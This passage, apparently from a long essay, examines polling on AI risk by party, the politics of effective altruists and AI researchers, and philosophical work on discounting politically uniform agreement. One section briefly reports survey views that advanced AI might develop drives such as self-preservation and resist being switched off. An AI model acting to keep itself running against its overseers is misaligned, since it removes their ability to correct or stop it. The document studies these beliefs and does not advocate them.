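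Support for slowing AI development depends on what people think they would give up. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favour of independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a rapid advance meant to keep America ahead of countries like China, but respondents weren't told that being careful might mean losing the lead. Politico's September poll raised that possibility, and Americans were split on whether slowing down would then be acceptable (quoted in Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

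Harris and Trump voters divide similarly over pausing AI development. In Politico's poll, 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. This 14-point gap is only a little larger than the 10-point gap over the risk to humanity, so different beliefs about the danger could explain much of the disagreement about a pause. Overall, 48 percent agreed, but support also depends on the alternatives offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

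Trust in the government to regulate AI follows party closely, though neither party has a settled view of regulators. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the percentage of each party with little or no confidence in the government or in companies.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
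|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 54 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

Between the two surveys, Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, and the more sceptical party became the more trusting one. People were probably judging the administration that would do the regulating. Anderson and Bishop describe a similar pattern in trust in the United States and the European Union. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Most Democrats want more regulation even though they doubt the government can provide it.

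The figures for companies are more surprising, because American AI companies did not change owners in 2025. Republicans and Democrats had distrusted them equally, but two years later distrust was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Democrats may have come to associate the companies with Trump, whose advisers and donors included prominent technology investors. The companies' conduct can't easily explain why trust rose in one party and fell in the other, unless the parties judged that conduct differently.

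### How party leaders could divide the public

Few people have time to study AI, so many may rely on the positions of politicians they already trust, which political scientists call party cues. These cues can divide the public when leaders of the two parties take visibly different positions, their supporters hear about it, and some supporters adopt their own side's view or reject the other side's.

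Suppose the two parties are the same size and half of each is worried about AI. Republican leaders then call the warnings a hoax, while Democratic leaders call AI an emergency. If one in five worried Republicans stops worrying and one in five unworried Democrats starts, 40 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats will be worried. The parties have split without anyone learning anything about AI, and the national total is still 50 percent.

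This process has been slow to take hold partly because Republican voters hear conflicting cues from prominent figures. Tech Brew (2025) describes a populist wing of the party at odds with its Silicon Valley supporters. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited states' power to regulate AI.

Voters also do not see AI as either party's issue. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In mid-September, Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats with AI. About two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed independents siding with Democrats on the issue. The advantage is small and changes from poll to poll, so voters probably have no firm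 idea of what either party stands for on AI.

### Signs of a partisan split

Trump resisted calls for a slowdown in September 2026, which gave Republicans a clearer cue than before. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, as did 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

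That 22-point gap is much larger than the gap in general worry that Annenberg found in the summer, but it may not mean that Republicans had become less worried. A question about speed comes close to asking whether to slow AI down, which Trump opposed. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Republican who feared that people would overuse AI and lose personal connections, but said the speed didn't really bother her.

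In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the issue in the poll closest to catastrophic risk. The share was similar in both parties. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competition with countries such as China, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment. A politician could divide voters over AI by talking about any of these differences, without disputing the danger.

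YouGov's results are the best evidence of a political split over extinction risk, because they compare answers to the same question over time. If Trump's dismissal of the warnings had persuaded conservatives, as in the simplest account of party cues, their concern should have fallen, but it stayed almost level. Perhaps it would have risen as much as liberals' did if conservative leaders had taken the warnings seriously. Liberals may also have reacted against Trump's support for the AI industry.

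A third possibility is that liberals heard more about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 48 percent of Democrats had heard a lot or a great deal about it, compared with 36 percent of Republicans. We can't tell from two readings three years apart which explanation is right, or whether the change came before or after September. Researchers could learn more from an experiment that shows a random half of respondents a statement from their party's leader, then asks all respondents how dangerous they think AI is.

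Some opinions about AI have moved in the same direction in both parties. Annenberg asked mostly the same people about data centres twice in 2026. Within about four months, opposition to building one nearby rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. The party gap over whether the government had regulated AI too little barely changed, from 24 points to 22, so partisan division was not growing on every question before September. Polls since then suggest that the parties have begun to divide over extinction and the pace of development, but 60 percent of Trump voters see at least a moderate risk.

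### Evidence from other countries

Surveys outside the United States also find that politics affects some attitudes to AI but not others, which suggests that the American results don't just reflect the peculiarities of the country's two parties. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, analysed British opinion using separate left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales, following Evans, Heath and Lalljee. They asked about eight uses of AI and subtracted each person's concern from the benefit that person saw, giving scores that could run from −3 (all concern and no benefit) to +3. The table compares the third of respondents at each end of each political scale.

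| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding who can receive welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People's politics were most strongly related to their views on uses of AI that would give the state more power over people, and hardly related to their views on AI in cancer scans. Left and right did not differ over driverless cars, but libertarians were less negative about them than authoritarians were, a difference that a left–right scale alone would have missed. For most uses, the relationship with politics remained after Sippy and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills, though it was fairly weak. Support for regulating AI was equally high on the left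 and the right.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented policy proposals that favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety over innovation, a preference about four times as strong as those on the other two points.

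Lundgren and Tallberg found that political ideology predicted neither how much people supported regulation nor which kind they preferred. People who thought AI was risky supported regulation more and cared more about safety. The ideology result needs some caution because it was adjusted for perceived risk. If ideology affects people's views on regulation by changing how risky AI seems, this adjustment would hide its effect. Adjusting for design choices could have hidden an effect in the same way in the original study of the 71 teams.

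Their comparison of how the left and the right chose between proposals does not have this problem, and it also showed no difference. However, it pools seven countries where "left" can mean quite different things, so opposite patterns in two countries could cancel out. The proposals were about AI in workplaces, policing and war, and the British survey was about everyday uses, so both studies are better evidence about general worry and policy than about belief in extinction from AI.

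### What public opinion can show about experts

YouGov's 2023 poll is the most useful public result for judging experts. It found liberals and conservatives about equally concerned about extinction from AI, before the parties had clear positions on it. If left-wing or right-wing values were enough to make people fear or dismiss an AI catastrophe, the two groups should already have differed. An expert's fear of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of their politics on its own, and anyone who explains that fear by politics needs evidence about the expert.

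Experts could still be more politically divided than the public. They have chosen to work on AI, often alongside people who share their outlook, and they have had time to connect their opinions about it with their other beliefs. Ditto and colleagues pointed out that knowledge does not always protect people from political bias. A poll of the public therefore cannot rule out a shared error among a few thousand researchers.

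The number of worried citizens is also poor evidence that AI is dangerous. Most people have learned about the risk from the same researchers, executives and news reports, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond what those sources provide. Politico's poll came just after a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning and the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. Only 26 percent of respondents dismissed the industry's warnings as a marketing stunt. Few of the rest can have checked whether the warnings are accurate, though they may be right to take them seriously.

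If the public divides by party over AI risk, that will not show that experts formed their opinions for partisan reasons. Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of AI in 2013, so he cannot have taken the idea from a party dispute in 2026. But people who enter the field after such a dispute might choose their side partly because of it.

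## Politics among AI researchers and AI safety advocates

Surveys have measured the politics of people who work on AI and how much they fear it, but few have examined how the two are related. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing groups. It suggests that left–right politics explains little of the difference between those who worry about AI and those who dismiss the concern, partly because both groups seem to be mostly on the left.

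### Effective altruists

The effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, regularly surveys its members. In the 2024 survey, which had 2,078 respondents, 70 percent leaned left, 11.9 percent were in the centre and 4.5 percent leaned right. Another 7.3 percent chose "libertarian", a separate option. Respondents on the left outnumbered those on the right by about 16 to 1, a much higher ratio than among American faculty in broad surveys.

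The survey has included a question about politics since 2014, except in 2020. The centre-left share has grown steadily over that time. The libertarian share is lower than in the early years but has changed little recently.

Between 2022 and 2024 the share calling themselves simply "left" fell. The organisers could trace several hundred people from one survey to the next, and many had changed their label. Of 228 people who had chosen "left" in 2022, 61 now chose "centre left", while only 7 of 292 had moved the other way. The number of respondents also fell by about 40 percent. People on the left were about as likely as centrists to be missing from the later survey, although one member suspected that leftists had quit over the movement's scandals. People on the right were somewhat more likely to be missing, but there were only 79 of them to begin with.

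Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, because there is no list of effective altruists to compare them with. The organisers suspect that less involved members reply less often. But the sample is unlikely to be biased enough to hide a libertarian majority, since libertarians would make up half the movement only if they were about 13 times less likely than other members to reply.

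The figures are therefore evidence against describing the movement's members as libertarian. They are weaker evidence about its leaders, because a survey gives a student and a billionaire donor equal weight, and critics such as Gebru and Torres care mostly about the donors. Many members also combine left-leaning politics with a liking for markets, which the figures don't show because people could choose only one label.

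### Why the movement leans left

Members have argued on the movement's online forum about whether the skew is a problem. One commenter, who identified as centre-right and libertarian, pointed out that many people would treat an equally lopsided racial or sexual make-up as evidence of discrimination. The commenter could also imagine conservatives having founded the movement out of frustration with well-meaning but ineffective government programmes, which suggests that its politics depend partly on who happened to start it.

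Others offered explanations that did not involve discrimination:

- Conservatives give more weight to family, community and nation, so a movement that sends money to distant strangers attracts fewer of them.
- Effective altruists are mostly young, educated, urban professionals, who lean left anyway. One commenter called the skew an "artifact" of this, and described the movement's real ideology as a technocratic liberalism that also appeals to moderates on the right.
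- Conservatives may be less likely to come across the movement. In one survey, about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of it.
- A skew can sustain itself, because people prefer groups that contain others like them.

Age and education explain only part of the movement's leftward lean. In one of its surveys, 77 percent of American respondents leaned left and 2.1 percent leaned right, a ratio of about 37 to 1. Among all Americans aged 18 to 29, liberals outnumber conservatives by only 34 percent to 23 percent, and among those with postgraduate degrees by 36 percent to 27 percent. Differences in who has heard of the movement could double the ratio, but that would still leave a large gap unexplained.

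Differences in moral concern plausibly explain the political skew among advocates of foreign aid and animal welfare, but are a much less plausible explanation for AI safety advocates. One participant argued that an AI catastrophe would kill a conservative's family and destroy his nation along with everyone else's, so he doesn't need any special concern for strangers to want to prevent it. Religious conservatives might even be more suspicious than average of AI and the companies that build it. If so, the AI safety movement's skew probably reflects its origins in charity more than anything about AI.

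### Politics and priorities within the movement

A movement can be both left-leaning and worried about AI without one causing the other. The 2024 survey also asked how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, and about 1,850 people answered. AI risk was a top priority for 35 percent of them, and global health and poverty for 30 percent. The published analysis tested whether age, sex, ethnicity, student status, years in the movement and involvement predicted these priorities, but not whether politics did.

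In the published figures, right-leaning and libertarian respondents together made up 11.8 percent of the sample. Even if all of them had made AI a top priority, they would be only a third of the respondents who did. At least two thirds of those respondents were therefore on the left, in the centre or outside these categories, so concern about AI within the movement is not mainly a right-wing or libertarian position.

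Changes over time also fit poorly with a political explanation. In 2015 global poverty was clearly the movement's leading cause. AI risk has steadily gained support since then and has now caught up, although the movement leaned left throughout. The movement's libertarian share fell over the same period, the opposite of what we would expect if libertarians were the source of the concern. However, group trends can hide what individuals think, and AI itself changed a great deal in those years.

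Involvement in the movement was the strongest predictor of people's priorities. Highly involved members gave AI a higher priority, while less involved members favoured global poverty and climate change. Giving AI a high priority was also associated with several philosophical views, including caring most about the very long-term future, being willing to back projects that will probably fail but could do enormous good, and disagreeing that the movement should usually defer to mainstream experts. These views don't belong to either political party, but a group can share philosophical errors as easily as political ones. The link with involvement is ambiguous because active members may have heard better arguments or absorbed their friends' opinions, or people already worried about AI may have become active because the movement offers jobs in the field.

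Members can also give AI a high priority without thinking the danger is high, and their answers depend on the wording and the sample. Highly involved members put AI first in the larger survey, but a smaller survey the same year asked about 250 active members how "promising" each cause was, and they rated AI below global health and animal welfare.

The movement already has data that could fill the gap in the analysis. If the percentages apply to the whole sample, the sample includes roughly 90 people on the right, 150 libertarians and over 1,400 people on the left. That is enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points between the shares of people on the left and right who put AI first, though a small difference would be easy to miss.

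### Alignment researchers and rationalists

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, so they are closer to the technical question than most effective altruists. The smaller 2024 survey also covered about 125 of them, at universities, charities, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. About 55 percent called themselves progressive to some degree, compared with about 80 percent of the effective altruists surveyed. Only four of the researchers called themselves conservative. Many of the rest wrote in their own labels, so a left–right scale probably describes this group poorly.

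On a questionnaire about moral values, alignment researchers scored higher than the other group on "liberty", which covers resisting government control and defending the right to personal wealth. Yet more than 60 percent of them supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Gebru and Torres might see the liberty scores as support for their account, but a group that simply wanted to free technology companies from restraint would be unlikely to favour a slowdown.

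This survey also came closer than the larger one to linking politics with opinions about AI. The organisers trained a program to predict researchers' views of a slowdown from their personality and moral values, and the liberty score was the most useful predictor. A reader had suggested that the field's high liberty scores explained why so much of it did not support PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. One of the organisers replied that most alignment researchers did support a pause or slowdown, and cited the program's result as evidence that attitudes to liberty affected their willingness to do so. The result is hard to interpret further because the write-up does not give the size or direction of the relationship. It also concerns views on a policy rather than on the likelihood of catastrophe.

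The sample was small and largely self-selected. The organisers recruited people through posts on two websites and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. The field's apparent opinion on a slowdown also depends on who counts as a researcher. One participant found that about 55 percent of those who had published an alignment paper supported a slowdown, compared with about 75 percent of those who had not.

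The annual survey of people who read Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, is a large source of data on rationalists, another of the movements that Gebru and Torres criticise. *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports that 5,981 readers responded but gives no political breakdown. About 5,500 agreed to share their answers, but the public file leaves out some political questions that "people might get in trouble for answering honestly". Alexander offers fuller data to people who explain why they need it.

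### AI researchers in general

Most AI researchers are neither effective altruists nor alignment specialists. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, along with 825 American adults, for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The survey was about whether AI systems could have experiences such as pain, but it also asked respondents to place themselves on a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and 459 of the researchers did.

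The table compares the groups in percentages. The figures for AI researchers and American adults come from Dreksler and colleagues' data, with anyone below 5 counted as left and anyone above 5 as right.

| Group, 2024 | Left | Right | Centre, libertarian or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 70 | 4.5 | 26 |
| Alignment researchers | about 55 | about 3 | about 42 |
| AI researchers | 70 | 16 | 14 |
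| American adults | 44 | 37 | 18 |

Effective altruists and ordinary AI researchers are equally likely to be on the left. Effective altruists are less likely to be on the right, but part of that difference comes from how the survey questions were designed. The effective altruism survey offered "libertarian" as a separate answer, while libertarian AI researchers had to place themselves on a left-right scale. If all the libertarian effective altruists had placed themselves on the right, about 12 percent of effective altruists would have been counted as right-leaning.

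AI researchers are also mostly moderate. Over half chose 2, 3 or 4, and only 5 percent chose 0, compared with 12 percent of the American public. But fewer than half the researchers lived in North America and about half came from Asia, so "left" may have meant quite different things to them. One in five did not answer the question, and only 6 percent of those invited took part in the survey. The invitation did not reveal the survey's topic beyond AI, so people probably did not take part because of strong feelings about machine consciousness.

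Dreksler and colleagues tested whether politics predicted researchers' answers, after adjusting for age, sex, religiosity and how often they used AI tools. Researchers further to the right were more willing to protect the welfare of businesses and less willing to protect AI systems that could have experiences. They also gave more weight to the opinions of policymakers and the public when judging whether an AI system has experiences. Politics did not significantly predict when researchers expected such systems to exist. Only AI tool use did, with more frequent users expecting such systems sooner.

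This fits the idea that politics affects what people value more than what they predict. It is only indirect evidence about views on AI catastrophe, because whether a machine is conscious doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. Dreksler and colleagues also call these analyses exploratory. They ran many tests and did not correct for that, so some of the links may be due to chance. Extreme forecasts also make the result on timing less reliable.

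Politics and regulation were linked more clearly among the public. Americans further to the right were less likely to want immediate government regulation of AI systems with experiences, and more likely to want governments never to regulate them. Dreksler and colleagues report no such link among researchers, but they describe only some of their significant results. Only half the sample saw each governance statement, so perhaps 40 right-leaning researchers answered each one, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

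The researchers sampled were well to the left of the public sample, but 41 percent of them wanted immediate regulation of such systems, compared with 66 percent of the public. If politics were the main influence, the researchers should have been keener on regulation. Something about being an AI researcher, perhaps knowledge of the technology or an interest in developing it freely, outweighed whatever effect their politics had.

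### What researchers worry about most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 4,260 researchers, in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the replies into categories. Only 3 percent named a threat to human existence. Another 4 percent were most worried about whether AI would remain under control and serve human interests, a category that overlaps with fear of catastrophe but also includes milder problems. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs each came up more often.

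O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, and criticise surveys that ask for the probability of extinction. The main survey they criticise covered 2,778 researchers in 2023. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40 percent of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. The two results are compatible, since a researcher who gives catastrophe a one-in-ten chance may still worry most about misinformation because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues' question shows what is most on researchers' minds, but not how many dismiss the risk of catastrophe.

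O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers' worries with their sex, workplace, optimism about AI and some other attitudes, but not with their politics. They describe an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, that examined political ideology, but they do not mention what it found about ideology. That survey measured perceptions of AI's risks in general rather than belief in catastrophe. It found that 41 percent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public.

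Differences between groups are still evidence against a simple left–right explanation. Effective altruists and AI researchers include the same share of people on the left, but over a third of effective altruists rank AI as their top priority, while hardly any AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry. The two groups were asked different questions, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. But if being on the left made people fear AI catastrophe, or dismiss it, the two groups' views should have been more alike.

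### Knowledge as another explanation

Experts may disagree because they know different things. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety research and four from ordinary machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

Field found that their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while the other thought advanced systems would develop their own drives, including self-preservation. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

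| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Current methods can produce AI that does science better than the best humans | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Participants who knew the least about safety research were the least worried. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the other participants.

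The evidence is weak for Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research rather than disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Safety researchers, who made up 9 percent of the sample, could have produced much of this correlation by themselves, since they learn such terms at work and are very worried about AI risk. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

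Concern about AI risk could also lead people to learn about AI safety, rather than the other way around. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a good reason to read about how to prevent it, while someone who thinks the idea is silly does not. People who can define "transubstantiation" are probably more likely than average to be Catholic, but that doesn't show that everyone else rejects the doctrine out of ignorance. An expert who dismisses the risk could also reverse Field's argument and attribute the safety researchers' concern to ignorance, because they knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

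Field tested whether information changes people's opinions. Participants read one of four passages chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Participants' opinions changed little, and Field could not show that any of the warnings had an effect. But a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a subject well, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

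The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had sceptics and concerned people argue at length about AI risk, but their views changed little. If they disagreed mainly because they didn't know each other's arguments, a long discussion should have brought them closer. Politics could explain why they didn't change their views much, but so could different starting assumptions about how often new technologies cause disasters, or about how much weight to give an argument that nobody can yet test.

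Field's survey did not examine participants' political views, so it can't separate the effects of knowledge from those of politics. It does show a familiar problem with asking the best-informed people, since the experts who know most about AI safety are mostly people who chose to work on it, and most of them were probably worried about AI before they became experts.

### The politics of dismissive experts

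Even less is known about the politics of experts who dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe, because they have no movement that surveys its members. The best-known people who play down the risk have very different politics. Sacks and Andreessen oppose heavy regulation, while Gebru criticises the technology industry from the left. Their views are little evidence of the politics of a typical researcher who thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

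Two anonymous comments in Field's survey show the same range. One participant complained that America was restricting AI while "enemy nations" overtook it. Another thought corporations using AI unethically were a more pressing risk than an evil AI. The first comment sounds nationalist and the second sounds critical of capitalism, but neither proves what the participant's politics are or that they dismiss catastrophe altogether.

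Most AI researchers who think catastrophic risks are overstated are probably not on the right, because few AI researchers are. In Field's sample, 43 percent agreed that people overstate these risks, and in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 16 percent of AI researchers were right-leaning. If both figures hold for AI researchers generally, then even if every right-leaning researcher thought the risks overstated, they would make up only 37 percent of those who did. If politics made no difference, they would make up 16 percent, and about 70 percent of that group would be on the left.

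This estimate combines two small samples and can't show whether right-leaning researchers are more dismissive than their colleagues. Finding out would require a survey that asks the same researchers about both their politics and the probability of catastrophe. It should also measure views on economics and personal freedom separately, as Evans, Heath and Lalljee did with British voters.

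## How far to discount agreement within one political group

Even if a survey recorded every AI expert's politics and estimate of the chance of catastrophe, an outsider would still have to decide how far to discount their agreement, meaning how much less weight to give it because the experts may share an error. Philosophers disagree widely about this. Sartwell (2015), in *Anti-Social Epistemology*, argues that giving weight to what most people like oneself believe is "exactly the wrong way" to find the truth. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) offers a more charitable explanation of why people trust their own party's sources more than others, suggesting that they may care about accuracy and have inferred that their side is more likely to be right.

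Neither view works as a general rule, because a group's agreement is stronger evidence on some questions than on others. Other philosophers have tried to describe how these questions differ.

### Which differences a consensus should cross

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks what best explains a consensus. Sometimes it is that the members know something, but he gives three other possible explanations. The members may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped watch. They may share a bias that also stops them from noticing their mistake. Or they may be hiding their disagreements. In 1956 leading American geneticists drafted a report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses, because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

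Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation for a group's agreement when the members use the same terms and standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence seem to support their conclusion, and the members are socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree.

To show why varied evidence is not enough, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. It then emerges that tobacco companies helped pay for all the studies, and this funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Miller would trust the consensus only if it included researchers without such funding, and non-smokers as well as smokers.

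Miller's examples mostly concern money, sex and ethnicity, but he builds on a proposal by Aviezer Tucker that also covers ideology. Tucker compares a good consensus to a controlled experiment. If the people who agree have no interest, ideology or bias in common, knowledge is the most likely explanation.

Miller objects that different biases can lead to the same answer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace long-term antacids with one course of antibiotics. These influences were largely unrelated, but all favoured the wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with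 the bacteria to challenge the consensus.

A consensus that fails Miller's test may still be true, and the people who share it may have excellent reasons for it, but their agreement adds no further support. The harder problem is deciding which differences matter. Miller wants diversity to guard against unexpected influences as well as expected ones, but no real group is diverse in every respect. For views on AI catastrophe, the differences that most plausibly matter are in politics, financial interest, professional training and membership of a movement such as effective altruism.

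### Beliefs that come in bundles

One sign that politics is shaping a belief is that people who hold it also tend to share other, logically unrelated beliefs. Hrishikesh Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* discusses nine American issues, including abortion, gun control, carbon taxes and the minimum wage. A view on one does not commit anyone to a view on the others. Yet in Simon Cullen's survey of 406 people, those who wanted a higher minimum wage also tended to think that the police unfairly target African Americans. The correlation was 0.44, about as strong as that between height and weight among male students.

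Joshi argues that partisans who think their side is right on all nine issues must also think the other side is wrong on all of them, even though the issues are unrelated. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain this, because people who guess between two answers are right about half the time. If physicists and members of the public took a hard physics test, the physicists' answers would cluster around the truth while the public's would be scattered, but American political opinions form two clusters. Joshi thinks this needs an explanation and finds no convincing one, since neither side is clearly more intelligent or less biased. Joshi concludes that partisans should be less confident and should look for the best evidence on the other side.

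Joshi thinks the most promising reply is that one side has better moral instincts. In surveys, conservatives respond more than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that these instincts mislead people, while a conservative could say that liberals miss something real. But the surveys measure sanctity partly with questions about chastity, which conservatives value anyway. Questions about the environment might reveal a liberal sense of sanctity.

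Joshi exempts libertarians, Marxists and others who derive their opinions from one principle, since it is no surprise that those opinions go together. But an error in the principle can make all of them wrong, just as an engineer who starts with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every later calculation for the landing wrong.

Hedden replies in *The Rational Partisan* that belonging to a cluster of people with similar views can be a sign that those views are right. Suppose many people think for themselves, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions. Only about 6 in 1,000 will get all ten right, but that will be the most common set of answers, because any particular set containing a mistake is less likely. Independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth, while a second cluster may consist of people who copied a leader. If someone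 is at the centre of one of these two clusters but cannot tell which, they have about an even chance of being right about everything.

Hedden and Joshi disagree less than this suggests. On any question that divides two clusters, Hedden's model lowers a member's confidence from 60 percent to about 50, unless other evidence favours one side. Where the clusters agree, it raises confidence almost to certainty. The model is weak here because it assumes that independent thinkers' errors are unrelated, which political homogeneity puts in doubt. It also predicts only a weak cluster around the truth. Among 100,000 independent thinkers, about 600 would get everything right, and about 400 would share any particular set of answers with one mistake, so something else probably produced most of the strong clustering in American politics.

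Joshi's argument suggests that if people's views on guns and abortion predict whether they expect an AI catastrophe, that expectation has become part of a partisan set of beliefs. Polls of liberals and conservatives suggest that this had not happened as of 2023 but has begun to since.

### When the cause of a belief matters

A belief's cause can also be a good reason for it, so "You only believe that because you're a liberal" is not necessarily an objection. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an influence irrelevant if it affects a belief without bearing on whether the belief is true.

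Her main example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true purely because of their meaning and statements whose truth depends on the facts. Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that his choice of university seemed to have decided his opinion.

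According to Vavova, White thinks discoveries like Cohen's are worrying only because they reveal disagreement among intelligent people. Vavova objects that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but their beliefs would still be suspect. A politically uniform field may likewise have no dissenters to reveal a problem.

Vavova's own rule is that people should revise their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason does not rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She imagines an experiment in which people read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, then learn that hidden images had primed half of them to find the data convincing. A convinced participant cannot argue that she must have been in the other half because the data really were compelling. She has an even chance of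 having been primed. The experimenter can ignore the possibility that he was primed too, because nothing makes it likely.

Under this rule, a critic who attributes a left-wing researcher's view on AI to politics has to show that left-wing politics makes people worse at judging the danger from AI, and must do so without assuming that the danger is imaginary. Pointing out that most of her colleagues are left-wing is not enough. People who fear catastrophe have to meet the same standard when they attribute others' calm to faith in markets. Vavova adds that nobody can correct for a bad influence without knowing how it has affected them.

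### Whether discounting makes every belief suspect

Parents, teachers and the decade people grow up in help shape everyone's beliefs. If such causes were enough to undermine a belief, they would undermine nearly all beliefs, including the belief that one should discount agreement within a political group. Doubt would spread quickly from one person's beliefs to another's because, as Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, most of what people believe comes from the word of others.

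White uses this objection against the strict rule that people must have independent reason to think they are reliable before they trust their conclusions. Nobody could satisfy the rule for all their beliefs at once, because they would have nothing left to argue from. White concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without an outside check. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin goes further, arguing that anyone whose evidence is good can regard a helpful upbringing as luck. Vavova replies that Dworkin's view would let people ignore proof that someone had hypnotised them.

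Her rule avoids general scepticism because it requires a positive reason to suspect a mistake. A friend's remark that you might be a brain in a vat gives you no such reason, since it tells you nothing new. You would have one if the friend admitted to tossing a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, because that would make the possibility much more likely.

The charge that "scientists are human, so their politics may mislead them" is weak because it applies to everyone. The Norwegian experiment in which social scientists marked down an unwelcome result about refugees supports a stronger charge, although ordinary surprise could also explain their response. There is no comparable experiment on AI catastrophe.

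Vavova's rule has a gap. A politically uniform field may never produce the evidence that would make its members doubt themselves, because none of them wants to test their shared views. Outsiders therefore have to look for that evidence themselves.

### What correlated errors cost

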